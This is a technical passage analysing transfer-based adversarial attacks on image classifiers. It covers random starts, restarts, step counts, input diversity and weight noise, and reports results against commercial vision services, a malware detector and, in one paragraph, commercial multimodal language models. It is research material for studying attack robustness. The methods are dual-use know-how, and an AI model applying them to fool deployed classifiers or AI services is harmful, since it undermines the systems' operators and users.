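The calculation also assumes that gradient signs never change during the run. If that were true, every PGD run whose steps add up to 2ε or more would end at the same point, with each value pushed to its limit in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues instead found widely scattered end points, with angles between them close to 90°, so many signs must change along the way. If a pixel starts at −6 and its gradient sign alternates at every step, it is still near −6 after 100 steps, whereas under I-FGSM it stays near 0. For such pixels, the offset from the random start remains however long the attack runs, and a linear loss can't show whether it helps or harms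 transfer.

Under a linear loss, a random start can weaken the attack or make no difference, but it can't strengthen it. PGD's lead on BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard must therefore have another cause.

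## Random restarts and the choice of which result to keep

A single random start improves transfer little or not at all, and in short runs it wastes part of the budget. Random restarts produce several adversarial examples of the same image and reliably strengthen white-box attacks, but none of the experiments below shows that restarts alone improve transfer. The main obstacle is that a transfer attacker has no good way to tell which result to keep.

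### A white-box attacker can check every result

An attacker who has the target's weights can run each finished example through the target to see whether it works. One success in 20 runs is enough, and the 19 failures only waste computation. In *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) increased the number of random starts from one to 20, which lowered the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks with published defences by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

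Those networks were built to resist attacks. Restarts have much less to add on ordinary networks, because one run usually fools them. To compare restart methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, Tashiro and colleagues cut the perturbation budget to 0.0005 on the 0-to-1 scale, about an eighth of one pixel level, so that the attacks would not all reduce its accuracy to zero.

Most transfer attacks use an ordinary surrogate and a much larger budget, so nearly every restart fools the surrogate and the attacker can't use that result to choose between them. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) attacked one ResNet-50 with PGD and tested the examples on a second ResNet-50 trained on the same images. The examples fooled the first network 98% of the time and the second about 20%.

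### Choosing by the surrogate's loss

The attacker could instead keep the example with the highest surrogate loss. This helps only if, across restarts on the same image, examples with higher surrogate loss also tend to have higher target loss.

Suppose that, over many restarts on one image, the two losses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the target's loss has standard deviation σ. Picking the run with the highest surrogate loss out of k then raises the expected target loss by

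ρ · σ · mₖ

where mₖ is the average of the largest of k standard normal draws, about 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.87 for k = 20. If ρ is 0.2, choosing the best of 20 runs raises the target's loss by about 0.37σ. If ρ is zero, the chosen run transfers no better than a single run would, and the other 19 were wasted.

Both ρ and σ may be small. Some ways of raising the surrogate's loss use features that the target doesn't share, which lowers ρ. In a related case, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before a single gradient step, which fooled the surrogate more often and other networks less often. Mądry and others found that 100,000 random starts ended at similar losses, which suggests a small σ, but they showed this only on the attacked model.

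Levy and colleagues tested two scores that use only the surrogate. Both depend only on the clean image, so they are the same for every restart and can't help choose between restarts. Measuring ρ directly would take little compute. It requires saving the surrogate and target losses for, say, 20 restarts on each of a few thousand images.

### The best case, and what it assumes

Restarts could help much more if the attacker were allowed to try every result on the target. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

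1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of k = 5 independent tries succeeds with probability p = 0.2, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so at least one succeeds 67.2% of the time, more than triple the success rate of a single try.

Real restarts fall short of this because images differ in how easy they are to attack. For one image, one surrogate and one target, runs from independently drawn starts are in fact independent, but p varies from image to image. Tries on an image with p near zero nearly all fail together. An average success rate of 20% can therefore lead to very different results after five tries:

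| How the 20% average arises | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every image has a 20% chance | 20% | 67.2% |
| Half the images have a 40% chance, the rest none | 20% | 46.1% |
| A quarter have an 80% chance, the rest none | 20% | 25.0% |
| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% |

The first row is an upper limit for restarts that all draw their starting points the same way. Any variation between images lowers the result.

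Transferability probably varies a lot between adversarial examples. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 copies of a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. They used one as the surrogate and made 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 images. For each example, they recorded the share of the other 100 networks that it fooled. The share averaged 0.36. Its standard deviation was 0.45 across all 10,000 examples, but averaged only 0.19 among examples of the same image.

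With a mean of 0.36, the standard deviation of the share of targets fooled can't exceed 0.48, so a value of 0.45 means that most examples fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. The contrast was even sharper on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the standard deviation was 0.18 overall and 0.02 within an image. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, and PGD restarts may vary by a different amount, but these results suggest that the choice of image matters much more than the choice among attacks on it.

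Trying every result on the target also turns a transfer attack into one that uses queries. Levy and colleagues give the example of someone trying to fool an airport face recognition system, who may be locked out after the first failure. In a similar example, Katzir and Elovici argue that even an 80% chance of success would be too low. For such an attacker, the relevant success rate is that of the one example they send.

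### Making the starts more different

If restarts fail because their results are too similar, more varied starting points might help. Uniform noise spreads the starts widely over pixel space but hardly changes the network's outputs. Tashiro and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with ten starts for each of 100 images. The average L2 distance between two uniform starts was 1.42 in pixel space and 0.38 between their output scores (the class scores before conversion to probabilities). The loss gradients at two starts pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

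Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), gives each restart its own direction in output space:

1. Draw a random point inside the budget, as PGD does.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Take two gradient steps of size ε that increase the weighted sum of the output scores, clipping to the budget after each.
4. Run PGD from the resulting point.

This raised the average distance between the starts' output scores from 0.38 to 6.41 and lowered the gradients' cosine similarity to 0.67. Much of the difference disappeared during the attack. The finished ODI examples were 1.09 apart in output space, compared with 0.57 for ordinary restarts. The ODI examples' gradients again had a cosine similarity of 0.88.

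The white-box gains were larger than those from adding more uniform starts. These are the accuracies of the six defended networks:

| Defence | One uniform start | 20 uniform starts | 20 ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature-scatter | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| Free | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
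| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

ODI takes two extra gradients per restart, so some of the gain might have come from extra computation. *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, the later version of the work by Tashiro, Song and Ermon, corrects for this by removing two steps from the PGD run. Over 20 restarts, ODI still reduced a robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.45%, compared with 46.06% for uniform starts.

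With a single start, ODI was weaker than ordinary PGD on the ResNet-18, and it overtook PGD only after several restarts. This makes sense if ODI's results vary more from run to run, since a white-box attacker can keep the better ones. A transfer attacker who can't tell which runs are better doesn't get this benefit.

The first version of the work also includes a transfer experiment on CIFAR-10 with three networks of the same architecture. One was trained normally, and the other two, one from Mądry's group and one trained with the TRADES method, were adversarially trained. Each attack used 20 restarts.

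| Surrogate | Target | Uniform starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Ordinary | 69.95% | 63.98% |
| TRADES | Ordinary | 62.25% | 57.92% |
| Ordinary | Mądry | 84.44% | 83.83% |
| TRADES | Mądry | 68.04% | 65.24% |
| Ordinary | TRADES | 82.02% | 81.71% |
| Mądry | TRADES | 70.22% | 67.39% |

The target's accuracy is lower with ODI in all six pairs, by 0.3 to 6.0 points. Tashiro and colleagues conclude that ODI examples transfer better, but they measure the target's accuracy against all 20 examples of each image. An attack on an image apparently counts as successful if any of the 20 fools the target, which is the best case from the formula above. More varied examples would do better on this measure even if the average one transferred no better. They also report no result for a single start, so we can't tell how much the restarts contributed. The gains are smallest with the ordinary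 surrogate, which is the usual kind in transfer attacks.

ODI's variety carries over to other networks. Tashiro and colleagues used a VGG-19 surrogate to choose directions for small changes to an image, and the output scores of a ResNet-50 target differed about ten times as much as with Gaussian noise (an average distance of 0.79, compared with 0.07). They used these directions to guide attacks that query the target, where the attacker sees which changes work, and cut the average number of queries in one of them from 909 to 242.

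### Ranking the results with other surrogates

An attacker who can't query the target can still test the results on other models. Levy and colleagues make each example on one surrogate and score it on three other models, none of which is the target. The score is the average probability that the three models assign to wrong classes, so a high score means the example also fools models that weren't used to make it.

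The score works very well for choosing which images to attack. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate and a ViT-B/16 target on ImageNet, PGD examples succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, but the top-scoring 5% succeeded 97.1% of the time. This fits the large differences between images that Katzir and Elovici found.

Choosing among several attacks on one image helped only modestly. Levy and colleagues ran PGD 27 times per image with random starts, but they also randomized the step size (0.1 to 0.3 pixel levels) and the number of steps (10 to 20), so the steps of a run add up to between 1 and 6 levels. On ImageNet the budget was 4 levels, so under the linear calculation for random starts these runs achieve between 23% and 94% of the useful change. The runs that moved furthest may have scored highest, in which case the modest gain isn't evidence that restarts help.

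*PEAS* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) compares random starts with small alterations to the image. It makes 200 altered versions of an image, attacks each one on the surrogate, and keeps the result that scores highest on three other models. The alterations include rotations of up to 2 degrees on ImageNet, shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height, blurring, and small changes in colour and contrast. One variant applies a single random alteration to each version, and the other applies them all.

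For comparison, they also ranked PGD runs that started from random noise inside the budget. The experiment covered 20 surrogate–target pairs on each dataset, with ε = 12.75/255 on ImageNet and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. These are the average success rates:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic PGD transfer, no ranking | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Best-scoring random start | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| Best-scoring version, one alteration each | 39.1% | 30.7% |
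| Best-scoring version, all alterations | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| Perfect choice among the fully altered versions | 76.0% | 71.9% |

Avraham and Mirsky call ranked random starts ineffective. That seems too harsh, since ranking improved the success rate in all 40 pairs, by 0.5 to 9.0 points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that restarts help transfer. But the attacker needed three extra models to choose which result to keep, so the gain doesn't come from restarts alone.

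An attacker with four surrogates could take gradients from all of them at once, as Wu and others did with three. This might work better than using three of them only to choose which result to keep. None of the five attacks that Avraham and Mirsky combined with PEAS takes gradients from several surrogates.

The altered images transfer better partly because they differ from the originals by more than the attack's limit. PGD applies its limit of 0.05 (on the 0-to-1 scale) to the difference from the altered image, not the original. In one example, the alterations alone changed a pixel of the original by 0.62. The alterations also fooled the ImageNet targets 16.5% of the time without any adversarial pattern. Choosing the best-scoring alteration raised this to 29.4%, compared with 27.0% for a full attack from ranked random starts.

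Exceeding the budget doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. When Avraham and Mirsky picked one attacked version at random, its success rate on ImageNet was 33.8%, so ranking added 17.5 points for the altered versions, compared with only 5.5 for the random starts. Ranking evidently helps more when the candidates differ more from one another.

The last row of the table also shows that such tries are far from independent. A quarter of the ImageNet images resisted all 200 altered versions, about what three or four independent tries would produce if each had a 33.8% chance of success. With 200 independent tries at that rate, at least one would succeed on practically every image. Random starts inside the budget vary less than these altered images do, so they are unlikely to be closer to independent.

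## The number of steps, with and without random image transformations

An attacker with spare computation could take more steps instead of running more restarts. More steps rarely weaken an attack on the surrogate, but they often make a deterministic attack less effective on other networks, where a single step can work better than ten. Attacks that randomly transform the image before each gradient computation, however, transfer much better with many steps than with few.

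### One step can beat many

FGSM is I-FGSM with a single step of size ε, so comparing the two means comparing step counts. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared them on 18 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to NASNet, which give 306 surrogate–target pairs. The main transfer experiments were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM, and I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. Two optimization attacks, EAD-L1 and C&W, which look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, transferred worse than both. The budgets were 0.1 to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 to 77 pixel levels, much larger than in most transfer papers.

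*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found the same ranking on four commercial image recognition services, where FGSM transferred better than PGD. The study tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, with 200 images each. Each service returns several labels per image in its own vocabulary, so the researchers built a dictionary of equivalent labels for each one and counted an attack as successful only if none of the returned labels matched the true class. With randomly chosen settings, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the examples, and always choosing FGSM added 7.3 points. An attack that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability also transferred better with one step than with several.

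A third example comes from malware detection and doesn't involve images. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. A random forest has no gradients, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its answers and used it as the surrogate. The inputs were 30 numerical features of Windows program files, rescaled to have the same spread. They changed the features, not the files, so a working program might not be able to have the altered features. FGSM's success rate peaked at 52.89% with a budget of 0.15, and PGD's peaked at 45.19% with a budget of 0.20. FGSM's success rate was higher at all eight budgets they tried, by 2.9 to 9.2 percentage points.

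### Surrogate overfitting

The usual explanation is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data. Similarly, a perturbation can exploit quirks of the surrogate's loss that the target network doesn't share. One gradient step is too crude to do this, but many steps can.

Xie and colleagues used this argument in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, and their results show the pattern. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 97.9% of the images, compared with 39.6% for FGSM. Against ResNet-152, however, I-FGSM succeeded on only 12.6% and FGSM on 19.4%. Attacking six networks at once helped a lot, as expected, because exploiting a quirk of one network is less likely to fool all six.

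Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) tested a similar idea in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. They made examples on a VGG-16 from 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. Ordinary I-FGSM succeeded on other networks 36.1% of the time on average. If early gradients transfer best, larger early steps and smaller later ones should help, but the four such schedules they tried had success rates between 35.7% and 38.4%.

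Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect from a different change. They took the gradients at a second copy of the image that started with random noise added, and applied the steps to the clean image. Even with equal step sizes, this raised I-FGSM's success rate to 48.9%. If their algorithm's momentum term was switched off for I-FGSM, the method amounts to adding the same noise pattern to the image each time the attacker takes a gradient, and leaving it out of the finished example. PGD also takes its gradients at a randomly shifted image, but it keeps the shift in the result, which can waste part of the perturbation budget. The gain with equal steps can't come from staying closer to the original image, since the noise moves the points where the gradients are taken further from it. The gain suggests that random noise can help transfer if it doesn't use up any of the budget.

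### Smaller steps and smaller perturbations

Step size is another possible reason for FGSM's lead, besides overfitting. Su and colleagues set I-FGSM's step size to ε/T, so using more steps also made each step smaller. A pixel can reach the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is plus in seven steps and minus in three, the pixel ends at 0.4ε. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, except those that would leave the 0-to-255 range. An iterative attack with the same L∞ budget therefore usually makes a smaller overall change.

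Perturbations with greater L2 length tend to transfer better. Mao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a perturbation's L2 length and the misclassification rate on the commercial services. The L∞ size had roughly no correlation with that rate after they controlled for L2 length. Increasing the L2 length at a fixed L∞ size also greatly improved transfer. FGSM perturbations have the greatest L2 length that an L∞ budget allows, which may explain some of FGSM's advantage over PGD.

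The malware results allow a rough check, because Alevcan and colleagues report how long PGD's perturbations were compared with FGSM's. On average they were 21.4% shorter. These are the success rates at the four largest budgets:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD | PGD's L2 length as a share of FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 0.788 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.782 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.775 |
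| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.770 |

PGD's perturbations at a budget of 0.10 were about as long as FGSM's at 0.078. Comparing PGD at 0.10 with FGSM at 0.075 instead of 0.10 reduces FGSM's lead from 9.2 points to 2.7. PGD's perturbations at 0.20 were about as long as FGSM's at 0.15, but FGSM still led by 7.7 points in that comparison. Perturbation length therefore seems to explain much of the gap at medium budgets but little at the largest.

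Alevcan and colleagues attribute the whole gap to overfitting, but some of their numbers don't support this. Their transfer score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Working backwards from the scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both FGSM and PGD at all eight budgets. If that is right, PGD didn't fit the surrogate any better than FGSM did. A constant rate would also contradict their statement that success on the surrogate rose with the budget, so there may be an error in the scores. Their PGD takes ten steps of ε/4 and its formula has no random start, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of randomness.

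A simple experiment could separate the effect of perturbation length from that of overfitting. After running I-FGSM, the attacker could push every pixel to the full ε in the direction it had already moved. The perturbation would then be as long as FGSM's, so any remaining gap in transfer would come from its direction.

### How input diversity works

Xie and colleagues wanted an attack that would fool the surrogate as often as I-FGSM does and still transfer. Training a network on randomly resized and cropped images reduces overfitting, so they did something similar to the image under attack. Their networks take 299 × 299 images, and each step of the attack works like this:

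1. With probability 0.5, resize the current image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels and place it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame, filling the rest with zeros. Otherwise, leave the image as it is.
2. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result.
3. Trace the gradient back through the padding and resizing, so that it gives a value for each pixel of the original 299 × 299 image.
4. Take an ordinary I-FGSM step of one level with that gradient.

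The finished example is still 299 × 299, because the resizing and padding affect only the gradients. There are 11,439 possible combinations of size and position. At ε = 15 the attack takes about 19 steps and uses about nine or ten of these combinations, and it repeats a sequence only by chance.

The table shows success rates on 5,000 images that all the networks classify correctly. "Adv." marks a network trained with ensemble adversarial training.

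| Surrogate | Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 (white-box) | 64.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 35.5% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 8.9% | 21.4% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 (adv.) | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 (white-box) | 75.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | 34.4% | 20.8% | 53.8% |
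| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 (adv.) | 12.4% | 5.4% | 13.0% |

Input diversity at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate on the ordinary targets in the table. With it, I-FGSM usually beat FGSM on those targets, though FGSM was still slightly better when transferring from Inception v3 to ResNet-152. FGSM was also clearly better when transferring from Inception v3 to its adversarially trained version.

Input diversity noticeably lowers the success rate on the surrogate when the attack is harder. Xie and colleagues also attacked six networks at once and tested the examples on a seventh. Input diversity lowered the success rate on the six by 1.1 to 8.5 points, depending on which network they held out, and raised it on the held-out network by 19.9 to 31.5 points. Transforming the image more often increased both effects.

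Both effects have the same cause. Suppose the surrogate has a quirk that only a very precise pattern of pixels can exploit. Moving the image by one pixel or enlarging it by 2% puts the pattern in the wrong place, so the gradient for one placement can point the opposite way from the gradient for the next. The steps then partly cancel, and the attack makes slower progress on the surrogate. A pattern that works in most placements gets pushed in the same direction again and again. Xie and colleagues suggest that such patterns are also more likely to fool other networks, whose decision boundaries resemble the surrogate's because they learned from the same images. (A related explanation is that the attack finds flatter maxima of the loss.)

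Stronger transformations may help more. Zhang and colleagues padded the image to three times its original size instead of 1.1 times, and the adversarial examples transferred better.

### Random transformations need many steps

A targeted attack has to make the target model give one particular wrong answer, which is much harder than causing any mistake at all. Su and colleagues found that targeted attacks with single-step FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, even on the network that supplied the gradients. Attackers who want a specific answer therefore need many steps and a way to stop those steps from overfitting to that network.

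In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe the attacks that won both attack tracks of the CAAD 2018 competition. They started from an earlier winning attack, I-FGSM with momentum on several surrogates at once. In their experiments, they randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient. They tested on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 32 pixel levels. The table includes two of the surrogates as well as NASNet, which was not a surrogate.

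| Attack | Steps | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Adv. Inception-ResNet v2 (surrogate) | NASNet (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100% | 96.4% | 0.52% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 10 | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 100 | 97.4% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 500 | 100% | 82.2% | 50.3% |
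| Momentum and random resizing | 1,000 | 100% | 91.7% | 71.5% |

The two 1,000-step attacks differ only in the random resizing and padding, which raised the success rate on NASNet from 0.52% to 71.5%. Without these transformations, going from 10 to 1,000 steps barely improved transfer. With them, ten steps fooled the surrogates less often than ten steps without them and almost never fooled NASNet, but the success rate on NASNet kept rising with more steps, up to the longest run tested.

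Attacks with random transformations need many steps because the useful direction adds up steadily while the random part mostly cancels. Suppose that at some pixel, the gradient favours the useful direction in 55% of random placements and the opposite direction in the other 45%. The probability that the pixel has moved the useful way overall is about 62% after ten steps (counting ties as half), 84% after 100 and 99.9% after 1,000. Real gradients change during the run, and momentum and clipping also affect the result, but long runs help for the same reason.

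An attacker can also reduce this randomness without taking more steps. Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which is deterministic, and reached 29.6% on NASNet after only ten steps. Combining the blur with random resizing gave 45.9%. Blurring a gradient gives roughly the average of the gradients for many slightly shifted images, as Zhang and colleagues note about another attack that uses blurring. One blurred gradient may therefore provide some of what random shifts provide over many steps. This is strong evidence that randomness isn't essential. It seems to matter more that the perturbation works across many versions of the image, and random draws are one way to find such a perturbation.

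The competition limited each team to 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, which allowed at most ten steps with that set of surrogates. Sharma and colleagues therefore submitted an attack that combined the blur with random resizing on half of the steps. With a limit of 100 steps, random resizing alone would have been a reasonable choice.

The effect of step count can also be confused with that of total distance here. Xie and colleagues increased the number of steps from 15 to 31 at a fixed step size of one level, and their input diversity attack transferred better with every increase. But the total distance a pixel could travel also rose, from ε to about 2ε. When they instead used smaller steps to keep the total at ε, adding steps hardly changed transfer. The extra distance therefore probably mattered more than the number of random draws for their untargeted attack. Targeted attacks may need more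 draws because their perturbations have to be more precise.

### The ten-step default

Most untargeted transfer papers still use ten steps. Wang and colleagues kept that setting in their benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, and used 300 steps for targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues trace the habit to the paper that introduced momentum, and argue that one setting can't suit every attack. They varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, with a step size of ε/T. I-FGSM was at its worst in long runs. Most attacks with momentum improved at first and then got worse. The table compares the usual ten steps with the best setting they found for each attack:

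| Attack | Ten steps | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| GIMI-FGSM (momentum from a trial run) | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| EMI-FGSM (gradients averaged along the last direction) | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| VMI-FGSM (gradients from 20 random neighbours) | 69.5% | 73.8% |

VMI-FGSM is the only one of these methods that draws random numbers at each step, and the only one that kept improving up to 20 steps. This fits the CAAD results, but VMI-FGSM also computes far more gradients per step, and averaging them may explain its stability. The default of ten steps hurts I-FGSM the most, so papers that use it as a baseline at that setting make their own methods look better than they would against a well-tuned baseline.

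The best step counts differed even more on Google's image recognition service. Zhang and colleagues used 2 steps for I-FGSM, 5 for MI-FGSM and 32 for VMI-FGSM. Together with changes to other settings, this raised the average success rate of five attacks from 23.6% to 35.2%. Each rate was measured on 100 images. If Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using the service's answers, an attacker who can't do that wouldn't get the full gain.

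Two 2025 papers support the claim that deterministic attacks don't benefit from long runs. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports that three attacks that accumulate gradients, including MI-FGSM, gained nothing from more steps. The paper's own method did improve, but each extra step also added more surrogates, so the steps alone can't be credited for the gain. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, I-FGSM transferred worse with more steps on models that process sound and video together. Momentum delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and transforming the input helped only to a limited extent.

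In the most recent test, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) ran a targeted attack on six commercial models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4, with 100 image pairs per model. The average success rate was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. Each average covers 600 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the small changes after 300 steps could be noise. But the drop at 400 steps occurred on all six models, so it may be real. For this attack, 100 steps was clearly too few, and ten would presumably have been far worse.

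### Which rankings depend on the step count

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM depends most directly on the number of steps, because the two attacks are identical at one step. In the usual untargeted setting of ten steps of ε/10, FGSM transfers better, and in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues it leads on both the seven ordinary targets and the five with defences. Their overall averages are close (30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM) because they include the surrogate, which I-FGSM fools almost every time. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, two-step I-FGSM would probably transfer much better than the ten-step version, but this wouldn't tell us whether the cause is less overfitting or a longer perturbation.

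The claim that FGSM transfers better than PGD has the same weakness. It holds in the commercial and malware studies for the settings they used, but neither shows that it holds for every step count and step size. It shouldn't be extended to targeted attacks, where one step rarely works.

Whether I-FGSM or PGD transfers better depends less on the number of steps than on the total distance those steps can move a pixel, because a random start leaves part of the perturbation budget unused only when that distance is small. A paper that reports only "ten steps" doesn't give enough information to predict which attack will do better.

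Input diversity beat plain I-FGSM at the settings Xie and colleagues tested, so that ranking seems fairly reliable for untargeted attacks. The size of the advantage is much less certain. In the targeted CAAD experiment, random resizing was ahead by less than one point after ten steps and by 71 points after 1,000.

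## Noise on the gradient compared with noise on the model's weights

Long attacks transfer much better when they randomly transform the image before computing each gradient, but other kinds of fresh randomness may not work as well. *LGV* reports that adding random noise to the gradient at every step didn't help at any noise size tested, while adding random noise to the surrogate's weights raised the success rate against all eight targets.

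### The two experiments

The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the targets were eight other ImageNet classifiers, including a separately trained ResNet-50. The researchers used 2,000 images that all eight targets classify correctly. Under the L∞ budget of 4/255, I-FGSM took 50 steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel's steps could add up to five times the budget. They also tested an L2 budget of 3. They ran each attack three times with different images, random seeds and trained copies of the surrogate, so the spread between runs includes variation from the surrogate's training, which TA-Bench could not measure.

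The first experiment adds noise e to the gradient just before the attack takes its sign:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y, w₀) + e))

Here w₀ stands for the surrogate's weights, and each entry of e comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.01 across the experiments.

The second experiment adds the noise to every weight and then computes an ordinary gradient:

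xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y, w₀ + e)))

Both attacks draw a new e at each step and compute one gradient per step. The weight noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, which the researchers chose on separate images. These are the success rates:

| Target | L∞, no noise | L∞, weight noise | L2, no noise | L2, weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 60.6% | 53.9% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 40.5% | 37.9% | 55.6% |
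| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8% | 39.9% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5% | 44.4% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 34.5% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 13.9% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Average | 23.1% | 31.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% |

The gains in the table run from 1.3 to 20.5 points. The paper's text gives 1.1 to 20.8, probably from a repeat of the same experiment. Weight noise helps most when the target resembles the surrogate. The 1.3-point gain against Inception v3 under the L∞ budget is about as large as the variation between runs, so it could be due to chance.

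Weight noise also takes more computation than it appears to. ResNet-50 contains batch normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages from the training images, and these averages are wrong once the weights change. The researchers recomputed them for each noisy network using a tenth of the training set, which amounts to five passes over the whole set for 50 networks. The attack also works only in a narrow range of noise sizes.

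### What gradient noise does to a sign step

A short calculation suggests why noise on the gradient does so little. Take one pixel value with gradient g, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ. The step goes up if g plus the noise is positive, and down otherwise. On average, the sign is

2Φ(g/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. Without noise, the sign is always 1 or −1. With noise, the average falls somewhere between:

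| Gradient divided by noise size | Average sign |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 |

Adding noise to the gradient before taking its sign makes the average step depend on the gradient's size. Pixels with large gradients still move almost a full step in the usual direction, while pixels with small gradients move mostly at random. When the noise's standard deviation σ is much larger than the gradient g, the average sign is roughly 0.8·g/σ, so the attack behaves like ordinary gradient ascent with very short steps and a lot of random variation.

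The formula depends on no network except the surrogate, so the noise is the same whether the target is a ResNet or a transformer, and it carries no information about which parts of the gradient other models share. Softening the sign could still help if large gradients were more likely than small ones to point the same way on the target. But it also wastes some of the budget. Suppose a pixel's gradient is a tenth the size of the noise. Over 50 steps, the pixel moves a net four steps in the useful direction on average, with a standard deviation of about seven steps, and the budget allows ten. Its final position is mostly random, much like that of a pixel that never recovers from PGD's random start.

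The calculation treats g as fixed. In a real attack, the jitter also changes where the attacker computes later gradients, which could affect the result.

### Was the range of noise wide enough?

The range covers five orders of magnitude, but that means little because *LGV* doesn't report how large the gradients were. As a rough estimate, if the loss were linear, moving all 150,528 values of the image by 4/255 would raise it by about 2,360 times the average absolute gradient. To fool a network that is nearly certain of the right answer, the attack must push the probability of that answer below one half, which raises the loss by about 0.7. The average absolute gradient would therefore have to be about 0.0003.

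Noise of 0.01 is more than 30 times as large, and it would cut the average sign to about 0.02. Noise of 0.0000001 would change almost nothing. At this stage of the attack, the range seems to run from negligible noise to noise that overwhelms the gradient, and the interesting levels lie between them.

It is less clear how the noise compares with the gradient in later steps. The gradient grows as the correct class loses probability, and an iterative attack often continues long after it has fooled the surrogate. If the loss rises by 25 in total, the average gradient is about 0.01, the same as the largest noise tested. In that case, the largest noise tested is roughly where noise would begin to matter for the late steps, which are the ones one would expect to overfit the surrogate.

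A test could easily remove this doubt by scaling the noise to the gradient at each step, for example from a tenth to ten times the gradient's average size. Such noise would probably still not improve I-FGSM, because the softened sign carries no information about other models. But the published sweep is stronger evidence that the noise sizes it tested don't help than that no size would.

### Weight noise as gradient noise with a pattern

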